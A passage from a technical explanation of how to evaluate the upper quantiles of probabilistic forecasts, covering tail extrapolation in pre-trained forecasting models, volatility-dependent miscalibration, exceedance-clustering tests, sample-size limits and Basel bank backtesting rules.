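| Normal | 24.5% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| Laplace | 25.3% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Student t | 26.6% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| Mixture of three Student t | 25.5% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepLévy | 26.2% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

The normal version was almost exactly right at the 75th percentile, yet outcomes exceeded its 99.5th percentile nearly 14 times as often as they should have. It still had the best result of all the models on a calibration statistic for the whole distribution. This statistic is the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution, so smaller is better, and it was 0.091 for the normal version and 0.126 for DeepLévy. Because the statistic measures gaps in percentage points, an excess of six points at the 99.5th percentile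 was too small to decide the ranking.

The rates at the 99.5th percentile overstate the problem in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues tested the models on periods of the two real datasets that they had selected for their heavy tails, and they simulated the third dataset from the same family of distributions that DeepLévy assumes. Each forecast consisted of only 100 random samples. Even with a perfect model, a new outcome would exceed the largest of 100 samples once in 101 cases, so no model could be expected to reach 0.5%. But that limit accounts for only about one percentage point of the normal version's 6.8%.

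### Quantiles that a model does not produce

Many recent forecasting models predict a few quantiles directly instead of choosing a distribution. When a user asks for a quantile outside that set, the software has to fill it in, which again requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for t0-alpha, a model they released in September 2026. Like TimesFM-2.5 in the household electricity study, t0-alpha is pre-trained. It predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Its training minimises pinball loss at only those five levels, so it never learns where to place a 99th percentile.

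The accompanying software accepts requests for any quantile level. It interpolates linearly between predicted quantiles, but outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 it returns the nearest predicted quantile, a rule known as clamping. A user who asks for the 99th percentile therefore receives the 90th.

Meyer and colleagues checked calibration on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, sales and cloud computing. Across all forecasts, 50.0% of outcomes fell below the median, and the central 80% interval covered 78.4%. They then requested six quantile levels outside the predicted range, first from the released software, which uses clamping, and then with exponential tails instead.

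| Requested level | Nominal share of outcomes at or below it | Clamping | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 10.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 89.3% | 98.4% |

With clamping, the median was perfectly calibrated, but 10.7% of outcomes exceeded the predicted 99th percentile. Exponential tails reduced that share to 1.6% and roughly halved the pinball loss at both the 1st and 99th percentiles, without retraining.

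The method draws an exponential curve through the two outermost predicted quantiles on each side. For the upper tail, this gives

Q(τ) = q(0.9) + [q(0.9) − q(0.75)] × ln(0.1 / (1 − τ)) / ln(2.5)

At τ = 0.99, the last two factors come to 2.51. If a hospital forecast puts the 75th percentile at 21,000 admissions and the 90th at 30,000, the 99th is 30,000 + 2.51 × 9,000, or about 52,600. The 99.9th is another 22,600 higher, because in an exponential tail each tenfold drop in the exceedance rate adds the same amount. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model for tabular data that uses the same kind of tail beyond its outermost predicted quantiles and straight lines between neighboring quantiles.

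Other time-series models obtain their extreme quantiles differently. Meyer and colleagues compared t0-alpha with three of them on 12 of the benchmark's tasks.

| Model | Source of the 99th percentile | Outcomes above it (nominal 1%) | Coverage of the central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | Its 90th percentile | 11.1% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | Extrapolation from its 75th and 90th | 2.4% | 79.8% |
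| TiRex | Its 90th percentile | 10.7% | 79.4% |
| Toto | 256 random samples | 2.4% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | Direct prediction, learned in training | 1.6% | 74.4% |

Chronos-2, which trains on 21 quantile levels including the 1st and 99th percentiles, had the best-calibrated 99th percentile but the least accurate central interval. Ranking these models by interval coverage would put it last, behind two versions that have no real 99th percentile.

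*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that extrapolating to the 1st or 99th percentile is unreliable when a model has trained only on levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and recommends retraining. The results for t0-alpha support the warning about clamping but suggest that a simple formula can provide much of the benefit of retraining at the 99th percentile. How well the formula works depends on the true tail, so a benchmark average over many kinds of series cannot show how well it will work for a particular one.

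### Where exponential tails are too light

In the Student t example, the true tail follows a power law. Suppose a model predicts the 75th and 90th percentiles exactly, and the software extrapolates from them.

| Requested level | Nominal exceedance rate | Clamping | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.46% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.19% |

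Exponential tails remove most of the error at the 99th percentile, but outcomes still exceed the forecast's 99.9th percentile nearly five times as often as they should, and its 99.99th about 19 times as often. The error grows because, with a tail index of 3, each tenfold reduction in the exceedance rate multiplies a power-law quantile by about 2.15 but only adds a constant to an exponential one. A good result at the 99th percentile is therefore no reason to trust the same extrapolation for a flood defence or capital reserve designed for a one-in-1,000 event.

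The formula can also err on the cautious side. If outcomes are normal, only 0.25% of them exceed the extrapolated 99th percentile. Extrapolating well requires some knowledge of the tail index, and two quantiles at moderate levels contain little information about it. Meyer and colleagues adapted a method that originally learned a tail parameter, and they expect that learning one would close most of the remaining gap.

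A tail that is too light can distort even a quantile that the forecaster fits directly. Rawat and colleagues examined this in quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile from other variables. Bayesian versions assume a distribution for the errors around the predicted quantile, usually an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. This assumption does not harm the quantile itself, because the best fit under it also minimises pinball loss.

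The protection disappears when the forecaster makes the distribution more flexible to fit the data better. Rawat and colleagues considered a version with an adjustable shape whose tails still fall faster than any power. They calculated what it would estimate from unlimited data if the errors followed a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A forecaster aiming for the 99th percentile would get the 94.5th, so 5.5% of outcomes would exceed it instead of 1%. Because the model is fitted to the whole distribution, its quantile shifts to compensate for a tail it cannot reproduce. A third version with power-law tails of index 4 came closer, at the 97.3rd percentile, but its tail was still lighter than the true one.

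On all three financial series, the power-law version had a pinball loss 1.9 to 3.4% lower than the asymmetric Laplace at the 99th percentile, but only the improvement for the Ibovespa was clearly larger than chance would explain. The power-law version did worse from the 90th to the 97th percentile, where financial losses exceeded its forecasts at only 33 to 55% of the nominal rate. Calmer markets in the test period contributed to this, since losses also exceeded the asymmetric Laplace forecasts too rarely at every level. But the power-law version gave higher loss forecasts than the asymmetric Laplace in this range, and a risk manager who adopted it for its 99th percentile would have held unnecessarily large reserves at the 90th.

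## Changing volatility and failures that pooled results hide

Rawat and colleagues found that part of the heaviness in financial tails comes from changes in volatility. Large price moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days, a pattern economists call volatility clustering. Engle and Manganelli (2004) point out in *CAViaR* that value-at-risk has to rise and fall with volatility because it is a quantile closely tied to the standard deviation.

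A forecaster who ignores changes in volatility can still have the right exceedance rate at every quantile level when all forecasts are pooled. The failure appears only when an evaluator separates turbulent periods from calm ones.

### Calm and turbulent periods

Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 in 90% of periods and 3 in the other 10%. Taken together, they follow the distribution

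F(x) = 0.9 × Φ(x) + 0.1 × Φ(x/3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below x. The pooled standard deviation is 1.34. An outcome more than four standard deviations above the centre occurs about once in 270 periods, against once in 32,000 for a normal distribution.

With only two levels of volatility, the far tail eventually falls as fast as that of the wider normal distribution. A power-law tail can arise if volatility varies over a range with no upper limit. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, use the standard construction, which draws a variance from an inverse chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with that variance. The outcomes follow a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, even though each one came from a normal distribution.

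Now suppose a forecaster in the two-volatility example issues the pooled distribution every time.

| Quantile level (τ) | Stated quantile | Exceedance rate, all periods | Calm periods | Turbulent periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 25% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1.43 | 10% | 7.6% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 1.93 | 5% | 2.7% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 3.85 | 1% | 0.006% | 10% |

A change in volatility doesn't move the centre, so the median is right in both calm and turbulent periods, but the upper quantiles are wrong in both. About half of all exceedances of the 95th percentile, and nearly all exceedances of the 99th, occur in the tenth of periods that are turbulent. The true 99th percentile is 2.33 in calm periods and 6.98 in turbulent ones, so a planner who prepares for the forecast value of 3.85 holds too much in calm periods and runs short in one turbulent period out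 of ten.

Collecting more outcomes would not reveal this failure, because the pooled exceedance rates are correct at every level. Changing the shape of the forecast's tail would not fix it either, because the forecaster needs to know the current volatility. By contrast, a normal forecast for a Student t outcome has a tail of the wrong shape, and with enough outcomes, counting those above its 99th percentile reveals the error.

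The same problem can affect a forecaster who correctly states a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Overall, 1% of outcomes exceed its 99th percentile, 4.54. But if the heavy tail comes from changing volatility, the exceedance rate is about 0.003% when volatility is at its median and 19% when volatility is at its own 99th percentile. Strähl and Ziegel treat such a forecast as ideal for someone who knows only the variance's distribution, but not for someone who knows the variance itself.

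Conditional calibration depends on what forecasters could have known at the time. Volatility clusters, so recent outcomes give some warning of turbulent periods. Without any warning, nobody could improve on the pooled forecast.

### Opposite errors that cancel

A forecaster can also have all the relevant information and misuse it. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues described earlier, in which each outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, includes such a case. The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but gives the correct distribution only half the weight. The other half goes to a normal distribution centred one unit higher or lower, depending on a coin toss.

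The PIT values are exactly uniform, and the proof is short. Suppose the toss sends the second half upwards, and let x be the distance from μ to the stated quantile at level τ. By the definition of the forecast,

τ = ½ × [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]

After a downward toss, the forecast has the same shape but lies one unit lower, so the stated quantile is at x − 1. The true probability of an outcome at or below the stated quantile is Φ(x) after an upward toss and Φ(x − 1) after a downward one. These two probabilities average to τ at every level.

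After an upward toss, 31% of outcomes exceed the stated median, 2.6% exceed the 90th percentile and 0.1% exceed the 99th. After a downward toss, the rates are 69%, 17% and 1.9%. These errors affect the median too, unlike those from changing volatility, but a pooled median check does not detect them because they offset one another.

To find the problem, an evaluator has to group the forecasts by the right variable. Grouping by μ does not work, because the coin toss is independent of μ and the errors cancel within each group. Strähl and Ziegel show more generally that the unfocused forecaster's PIT values stay uniform whatever the other forecasters in the example predict. Only a grouping that uses the unfocused forecasts themselves exposes the errors. Gneiting and colleagues call calibration "complete" if it holds in every subsequence of forecasts, which nobody can fully check with a finite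 record.

### Grouping by volatility known beforehand

The most direct check is to group forecasts by a measure of volatility and compute the exceedance rates in each group. The measure must have been available at the time of the forecast, because grouping by the outcome itself makes even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated.

Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, applied this check to forecasts of the next day's price range, measured as the logarithm of the day's highest price divided by its lowest. They used 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US-listed stocks over 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025. The forecasting method built 90% intervals from the 250 most recent forecast errors and adjusted its target after each hit or miss. Han and Lin grouped the days by the previous day's VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply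 for US shares.

| Days | Number of days | Coverage, funds | Coverage, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,520 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| VIX below 30 on the previous day | 3,364 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| VIX at 30 or above | 156 | 75.8% | 77.6% |

The high-VIX days make up only 4.4% of the total. A shortfall of 14 percentage points on those days lowers the funds' overall coverage by about 0.6 points, and slightly excessive coverage on the other days offsets this.

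The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 156 days belong to only 13 episodes, and the funds and stocks went through the same ones. Han and Lin resampled the calendar in 20-day blocks and obtained 95% intervals for coverage on high-VIX days of 63 to 87% for the funds and 66 to 88% for the stocks, both entirely below 90%. These figures measure two-sided coverage, so they don't give the exceedance rate of an upper quantile.

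Han and Lin trace the failure to the method's memory, which holds the last 250 errors. After a long calm spell, few or none of these come from turbulent days, so the interval is too narrow when the next turbulent episode starts. Adding the VIX to the model that predicts the centre of the interval did not help, and left the funds' coverage on high-VIX days at 74.6%. Reserving part of the memory for older errors from similar volatility conditions raised coverage on those days from 75.8% to 84.8%. Using all the older errors from similar conditions raised it to 90.1%, with intervals about 60% wider than the original ones. The reserved memory helped most in the first five high-VIX days of an episode, before the ordinary memory had filled with errors from turbulent days again.

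Other studies report the same pattern. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) compared several adaptive methods for forecasting the volatility of exchange-traded funds, and all of them had lower coverage when the VIX was in its top quarter than when it was in its bottom quarter. Outside finance, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a demand series in which forecast errors grew when demand was high, and the coverage of 80% intervals fell below 60% in some periods.

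A forecaster can let the quantiles follow volatility by using a GARCH model, which updates the variance of returns every day:

σₜ² = ω + a × (rₜ₋₁ − μ)² + b × σₜ₋₁²

Here rₜ₋₁ is the previous return, μ is the mean return, and ω, a and b are constants fitted to past data. A large move in either direction raises the next day's variance, and the effect then fades.

*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025) compared GARCH models with simpler methods on 13 financial series, with 1,448 forecasts for each series between January 2019 and May 2025. One of the simpler methods, historical simulation, takes its quantiles from the last 252 returns. Engle and Manganelli had criticised such methods for treating every return in the window as equally likely and every older return as impossible, which makes the stated risk drop abruptly when a very bad day leaves the window. TCP fits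 quantiles to recent returns and widens the interval according to the last 60 errors.

| Method | S&P 500, all dates | S&P 500, February–April 2020 | Gold, February–April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 65.5% | not compared here |
| TCP | 95.2% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| GARCH with Student t tails | 95.0% | 94.5% | 70.9% |

Over the full period, TCP's coverage was as close to the nominal 95% as the GARCH model's, but in early 2020 its intervals missed 11 of 55 S&P 500 returns, when fewer than three misses were expected. The GARCH model did well on the S&P 500 but badly on gold, so modelling volatility does not guarantee good coverage. These three months are weaker evidence than the VIX groups because Aich and colleagues chose them knowing that the markets had been in crisis.

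### Testing whether exceedances cluster

An evaluator without a good measure of volatility can check when the exceedances occur. If a forecast ignores volatility clustering, its exceedances cluster too. Timing matters because, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes, several unpredicted losses in a row can quickly exhaust a bank's capital, and a simple count of exceedances does not reflect their order.

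In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most evaluations assumed constant variance and tested only overall coverage. The paper's independence test compares the exceedance rate after an exceedance with the rate after a period without one.

Suppose the forecaster who always issues the pooled distribution states the 95th percentile for 1,000 periods, and calm and turbulent spells last so long that the volatility rarely changes from one period to the next. A typical record would have these transitions:

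| | Next period: no exceedance | Next period: exceedance | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After no exceedance | n₀₀ = 906 | n₀₁ = 43 | π₀ = 4.5% |
| After an exceedance | n₁₀ = 43 | n₁₁ = 7 | π₁ = 14% |

The overall rate, π, is 5%, exactly as it should be. The test asks how much better two separate rates explain the record than one common rate does. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) gives the statistic as

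LR = −2 × ln{ [(1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)] / [(1 − π₀)^n₀₀ × π₀^n₀₁ × (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ × π₁^n₁₁] }

If exceedances are independent, this value is above 3.84 in about 5% of long records. Here it is 6.3, so the test rejects independence even though the number of exceedances is exactly as expected.

Christoffersen's test can detect this failure only if calm and turbulent conditions tend to persist from one period to the next. If each period were calm or turbulent independently of the one before, exceedances would not cluster, and the exceedance rate would be 5% whether or not the previous period had an exceedance. The rate in turbulent periods would still be 26%, but only an evaluator with some other warning of turbulence could discover it. The test also compares only consecutive periods, so it can miss clusters of exceedances that come two or three periods apart.

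### Regressing exceedances on earlier information

Engle and Manganelli set a broader requirement: the probability of an exceedance must not depend on any past information. Their dynamic quantile test checks this with a regression. In the version that Aich and colleagues used, the equation is

Hₜ − p = β₀ + β₁(Hₜ₋₁ − p) + … + β₄(Hₜ₋₄ − p) + β₅qₜ + error

Hₜ equals 1 if the outcome exceeds the stated quantile and 0 otherwise, p is the nominal exceedance rate, and qₜ is the quantile stated for period t. If the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, nothing on the right-hand side helps predict an exceedance and all the coefficients are zero. Including the four earlier values lets the test detect exceedances that cluster over several periods, and including the stated quantile lets it detect forecasters whose high forecasts are too high or whose low forecasts are too low. *Spectral backtests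 of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) presents tests of this kind as a way to check whether a bank has failed to account for changing volatility.

Aich and colleagues ran all three tests on the lower ends of their S&P 500 intervals. A return below the lower end is a loss above the 97.5th percentile of losses. The last three columns give p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as a rejection.

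| Method | Exceedances (36.2 expected) | Count | Independence | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 50 | 0.028 | 0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| TCP | 49 | 0.041 | 0.33 | 0.0008 |
| TCP with a correction for past misses | 48 | 0.058 | 0.30 | 0.0008 |
| GARCH with Student t tails | 56 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 36 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The corrected version of TCP passes the count and the independence test but clearly fails the regression. Filtered historical simulation passes all three. It divides past returns by their GARCH volatility, takes a quantile of the results and multiplies it by the current volatility. On 12 of the 13 series, it passed the count, the regression and a combined test of count and independence. The version with Student t tails uses the same volatility estimates, but 56 of its 73 misses on the S&P 500 were on the loss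 side, so the shape of the tail still matters after a forecaster has accounted for volatility.

The test results differed even more for a one-sided variant of conformal prediction with a nominal exceedance rate of 1 in 61. It passed the count test and the combined test on all 13 series, but passed the regression test on only two. With about 24 expected exceedances per series, any single result is uncertain. Eleven rejections are hard to attribute to chance, although the series are not independent.

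### Auditing forecasts by feature

These tests assume that the evaluator fixes the number of outcomes in advance. Someone who repeats a test every week and stops at the first rejection will raise false alarms more often than the nominal 5%. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test without this restriction. The test can also use any feature known before the outcome, such as a price or the day of the week.

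The test takes the form of a series of bets. An auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each outcome, chooses a stake λ using only the information available at that point. The wealth then changes by the factor

1 + λ × (1 − τ) if the outcome is at or below the stated quantile, and 1 − λ × τ if it is above

A negative λ is a bet on an exceedance. Limits on λ keep the wealth from falling below zero. If the forecasts are calibrated given the auditor's information, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the auditor checks, so an auditor who rejects calibration at that point has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

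In the two-volatility example, an auditor who can recognise turbulent periods could set λ = −2 in them and bet nothing in calm ones. At the 90th percentile, each exceedance then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.8, and each other outcome multiplies it by 0.8. These bets would be fair if the exceedance rate were 10%. At the actual rate of 32%, the wealth grows by about 19% per turbulent period and typically reaches 20 after about 17 of them. An auditor with no information about volatility has no profitable bet. Antonov and colleagues prove that, in general, an auditor with too little information still raises few false alarms but cannot expect to detect the failure.

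In practice, the auditor doesn't know in advance which bets will win, so an algorithm learns a weight for each feature as outcomes arrive. The weights indicate where the forecasts go wrong. Antonov and colleagues simulated exceedances that had the right overall rate but depended on whether the previous outcome was an exceedance. Over 1,460 periods, an auditor who ignored the previous outcome usually found no fault with the forecasts, while one who used it rejected them quickly in most settings. On 1,000 simulated sales series with correct forecasts, the false alarm rates stayed near 5%.

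The main application was to Chronos-2's forecasts of daily sales at 1,115 stores in the Rossmann chain. Chronos-2 is the pre-trained model whose 99th percentile did well on GIFT-Eval. Audits without features rarely rejected calibration at the central quantile levels, but audits that used promotions or Saturdays rejected it far more often. Chronos-2 had received both features as inputs but did not use them correctly. A second pre-trained model, Moirai-2, had higher rejection rates across all features.

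These failures reach the central quantile levels, so they resemble the unfocused forecaster's errors more than the effects of volatility alone. The overall exceedance rate at the median can be correct even when too many outcomes exceed the median on promotion days and too few do on other days, or the reverse. The rejection rates measure how often an audit found a problem but not how large it was, so an evaluator still needs the exceedance rate in each group. That rate is hard to estimate at the highest levels because the median store had only 391 forecast days, and about four outcomes should lie above its 99th percentile on promotion days and all other days combined.

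## Why few outcomes bear on the upper quantiles

A typical Rossmann store has 391 forecasts, so only about four outcomes should lie above the 99th percentile. Even if the forecaster has made no mistake, chance could easily produce any count from one to eight, or a rate from 0.3% to 2%. At the median, about 196 outcomes should fall on each side, and random variation is much smaller relative to that count.

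### The standard error of an exceedance rate

If the forecasts are calibrated at level τ and the exceedances are independent, each outcome lies above the stated quantile with probability p = 1 − τ. The number of exceedances in n forecasts then follows a binomial distribution with mean np, and the exceedance rate has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 forecasts, the formula gives these values:

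| Quantile level (τ) | Nominal exceedance rate | Expected exceedances | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error relative to the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 3.5 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 20 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 224% |

The absolute error shrinks towards the tail, but the nominal rate shrinks faster, so the relative error grows. The relative error there is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of exceedances, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts.

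An excess of ten percentage points is easier to detect at the 99th percentile than at the median. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, about 27 forecasts are enough to distinguish a rate of 11% from 1%, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 150. But planners who use the 99th percentile care about much smaller errors, such as a rate of 2% instead of 1%.

### How many forecasts reveal a doubled rate

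Suppose the true exceedance rate is twice the nominal rate. An evaluator wants a test that detects this with a probability of 80% and rejects a calibrated forecaster only 5% of the time. With a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, the required number of independent forecasts is

n = [1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(2p(1 − 2p))]² / p²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the standard normal distribution.

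| Quantile level (τ) | Forecasts needed | Expected exceedances if calibrated | Years of trading days | Years of weekly forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 790 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.999 | 8,000 | 8 | 32 | 154 |

At every level, the evaluator needs enough forecasts to expect seven or eight exceedances from a calibrated forecaster. Exact binomial calculations require somewhat more forecasts, because counts are whole numbers and the normal approximation is rough for small counts. The 69 Metaculus questions on AI progress that had clear answers would barely be enough for the 90th percentile, even if they were independent.

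### When no outcome exceeds the quantile

A record without exceedances may prove little about the true exceedance rate. If that rate is r, the probability of no exceedances in n forecasts is (1 − r)ⁿ. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero exceedances in n forecasts are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 3/n.

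If none of 200 outcomes exceeds its forecast 99th percentile, the true exceedance rate could still be 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the 1% expected of a calibrated forecast. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 forecasts without an exceedance, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Excessive caution is also hard to detect. A calibrated 99th percentile produces no exceedances in 250 forecasts about 8% of the time, so even a year with none cannot show, at the 5% significance level, that the stated quantile is too high. Larger samples can reveal the problem. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* cites a study of Canadian banks that greatly overstated their risk of loss from 1999 to 2005. Losses exceeded the stated 99th percentile only twice in 7,354 observations, whereas calibrated forecasts would have produced about 74 exceedances.

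### One year of bank losses

Bank supervisors face this problem every year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, requires banks that use their own risk models to compare each day's trading result with the 99th percentile of losses forecast for that day. Over the 250 trading days compared, a calibrated model should produce 2.5 exceedances on average, which the Committee calls exceptions.

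The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* puts a bank with up to four exceedances in the green zone, one with five to nine in the amber zone, and one with ten or more in the red zone. A multiplier in the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

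The next table gives the probability that a model stays within each limit. The last column applies to a separate rule for individual trading desks.

| True exceedance rate | At most 4 exceedances (green) | At most 9 (green or amber) | At most 12 (limit for a trading desk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (calibrated) | 89.2% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
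| 4% | 2.7% | 45.5% | 79.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 51.8% |

A calibrated model falls outside the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the nominal exceedance rate falls inside it in 44% of years. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones, and a looser limit would do the reverse. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off keeps both errors low, and gives this as its reason for having three zones.

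The increases in the multiplier also depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the stated 99th percentile is actually the 98th. If losses are normal, the true 99th percentile is about 13% higher than the stated one, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that fat tails may require a larger increase. For a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the 99th percentile is 30% above the 98th.

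For individual trading desks, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses two quantile levels. A desk must switch to the regulator's standard formula if it has more than 12 exceedances at the 99th percentile or more than 30 at the 97.5th in the most recent 12 months. A calibrated desk would average 2.5 and 6.25, so both limits are almost five times the expected count. A desk whose losses exceed its forecast 99th percentile on 5% of days stays within the first limit about half the time, and a desk with three times the nominal rate of exceedances at the 97.5th would almost never break the second. The rule therefore catches only gross failures, and it applies a separate limit to each level instead of testing them together.

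### Testing several levels together

A joint test can extract more information from the same record because it uses where in the tail each exceedance falls. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2018) designed one for bank models in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*. Their concern was expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a chosen percentile, which Basel rules use to set capital for trading. Expected shortfall depends on the whole tail above that percentile, but an average of four upper quantiles approximates it well. If all four are calibrated, the model's expected shortfall is probably reliable too.

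The evaluator chooses N levels, starting at 97.5% and dividing the remaining 2.5% into N equal parts. With N = 4, the levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. The evaluator then sorts the outcomes into N + 1 cells by how many of the stated quantiles each one exceeds. If the forecaster is calibrated, 1,000 forecasts will on average put 975 outcomes in the lowest cell and 6.25 in each of the other four.

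Suppose the observed counts are these:

| Outcome lies | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the 97.5th percentile | 975 | 975 |
| Between 97.5% and 98.125% | 6.25 | 2 |
| Between 98.125% and 98.75% | 6.25 | 4 |
| Between 98.75% and 99.375% | 6.25 | 6 |
| Above 99.375% | 6.25 | 13 |

Exactly 25 outcomes exceed the 97.5th percentile, as they should, so a test at that level finds nothing wrong. But too many of the 25 lie far out. Kratz and colleagues compare three statistics that measure the mismatch. With Oⱼ for the observed count in cell j and Eⱼ for the expected count, Pearson's statistic is

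S = Σ (Oⱼ − Eⱼ)² / Eⱼ

If the forecasts are calibrated and the sample is large, S follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Here S is 11.0, above the 5% critical value of 9.5, so the test rejects calibration.

That critical value becomes unreliable when the expected counts are small, as they usually are in the tail. The Nass test corrects for this by multiplying S by a constant c and adjusting the degrees of freedom to cN, where

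c = 2N / Var(S), Var(S) = 2N − (N² + 4N + 1)/n + (1/n) × Σ 1/pⱼ

and pⱼ is the nominal probability of cell j. In the example, c is 0.93 and the adjusted statistic is 10.2, against a critical value of about 9.0. The third statistic is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed counts under the nominal cell probabilities with their probability under the observed shares:

LR = 2 × Σ Oⱼ × ln(Oⱼ / Eⱼ)

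An empty cell contributes zero. The result here is 10.4, again above 9.5, so all three tests reject the forecasts.

### How much the extra levels help

Kratz and colleagues measured how often each test detects a bad model by simulating a forecaster who always predicts a standard normal distribution. They drew the outcomes from a normal distribution, a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, one with 3 degrees of freedom, or a skewed version of the one with 3, all with mean 0 and variance 1. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination of distribution and sample size.

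When the outcome distribution has 3 degrees of freedom, this is the earlier example of a normal forecast matched on variance. About 2.1% of outcomes exceed the stated 97.5th percentile, slightly fewer than the nominal 2.5%, but 1.4% exceed the stated 99th percentile, compared with a nominal 1%. About 0.9% exceed the stated 99.69th percentile, the highest of eight levels, which is nearly three times the nominal 0.31%.

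The table shows how often the tests rejected this forecaster. The single-level columns use a two-sided binomial test, and the other two use the Nass test.

| Forecasts | One level, 97.5% | One level, 99% | Four levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.6% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 16.2% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 22.3% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| 2,000 | 16.6% | 41.4% | 90.5% | 94.2% |

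With 1,000 forecasts, testing four levels jointly more than doubles the detection rate of a test at the 99th percentile alone. A one-sided binomial test at the 99th percentile has a detection rate of 30.5%, which narrows the gap only slightly. But a supervisor who adopted the joint test and kept the one-year record of 250 forecasts would hardly be better at detecting this kind of error, because only about six outcomes should lie above the 97.5th percentile and their positions provide little information. Kratz and colleagues recommend longer records in the 2016 version of *Multinomial VaR Backtests*.

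They prefer the Nass test with four or eight levels because, with two to eight levels, it rejected a correct forecaster in 3.5 to 5.0% of samples at every sample size. In samples of 250, Pearson's test with eight levels rejected a correct forecaster 8.5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio test's rejection rate varied from 10% with two levels to 2.3% with eight.

An evaluator can gain more power by assuming a particular kind of error. In the 2016 version, the likelihood ratio test allowed only for errors in the centre and spread of the forecasts after a transformation to the normal scale. With eight levels and 1,000 forecasts, it rejected the same forecaster 87.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the Nass test. But the evaluator has to fit the two parameters numerically, and Kratz and colleagues later chose the simpler version.

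Testing more levels mainly helps detect errors in the shape of the tail. In another experiment, Kratz and colleagues simulated losses from a GARCH model with Student t shocks, and each forecasting method used a moving window of 500 past values. In samples of 1,000 forecasts, the Nass test rejected a GARCH model with normal shocks 10.8% of the time using one level and 60.0% of the time using eight. For historical simulation, which ignores changing volatility, the rejection rate stayed near 40% regardless of the number of levels, and tests for clustering are better suited to detecting that failure.

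### Forty years of the S&P 500

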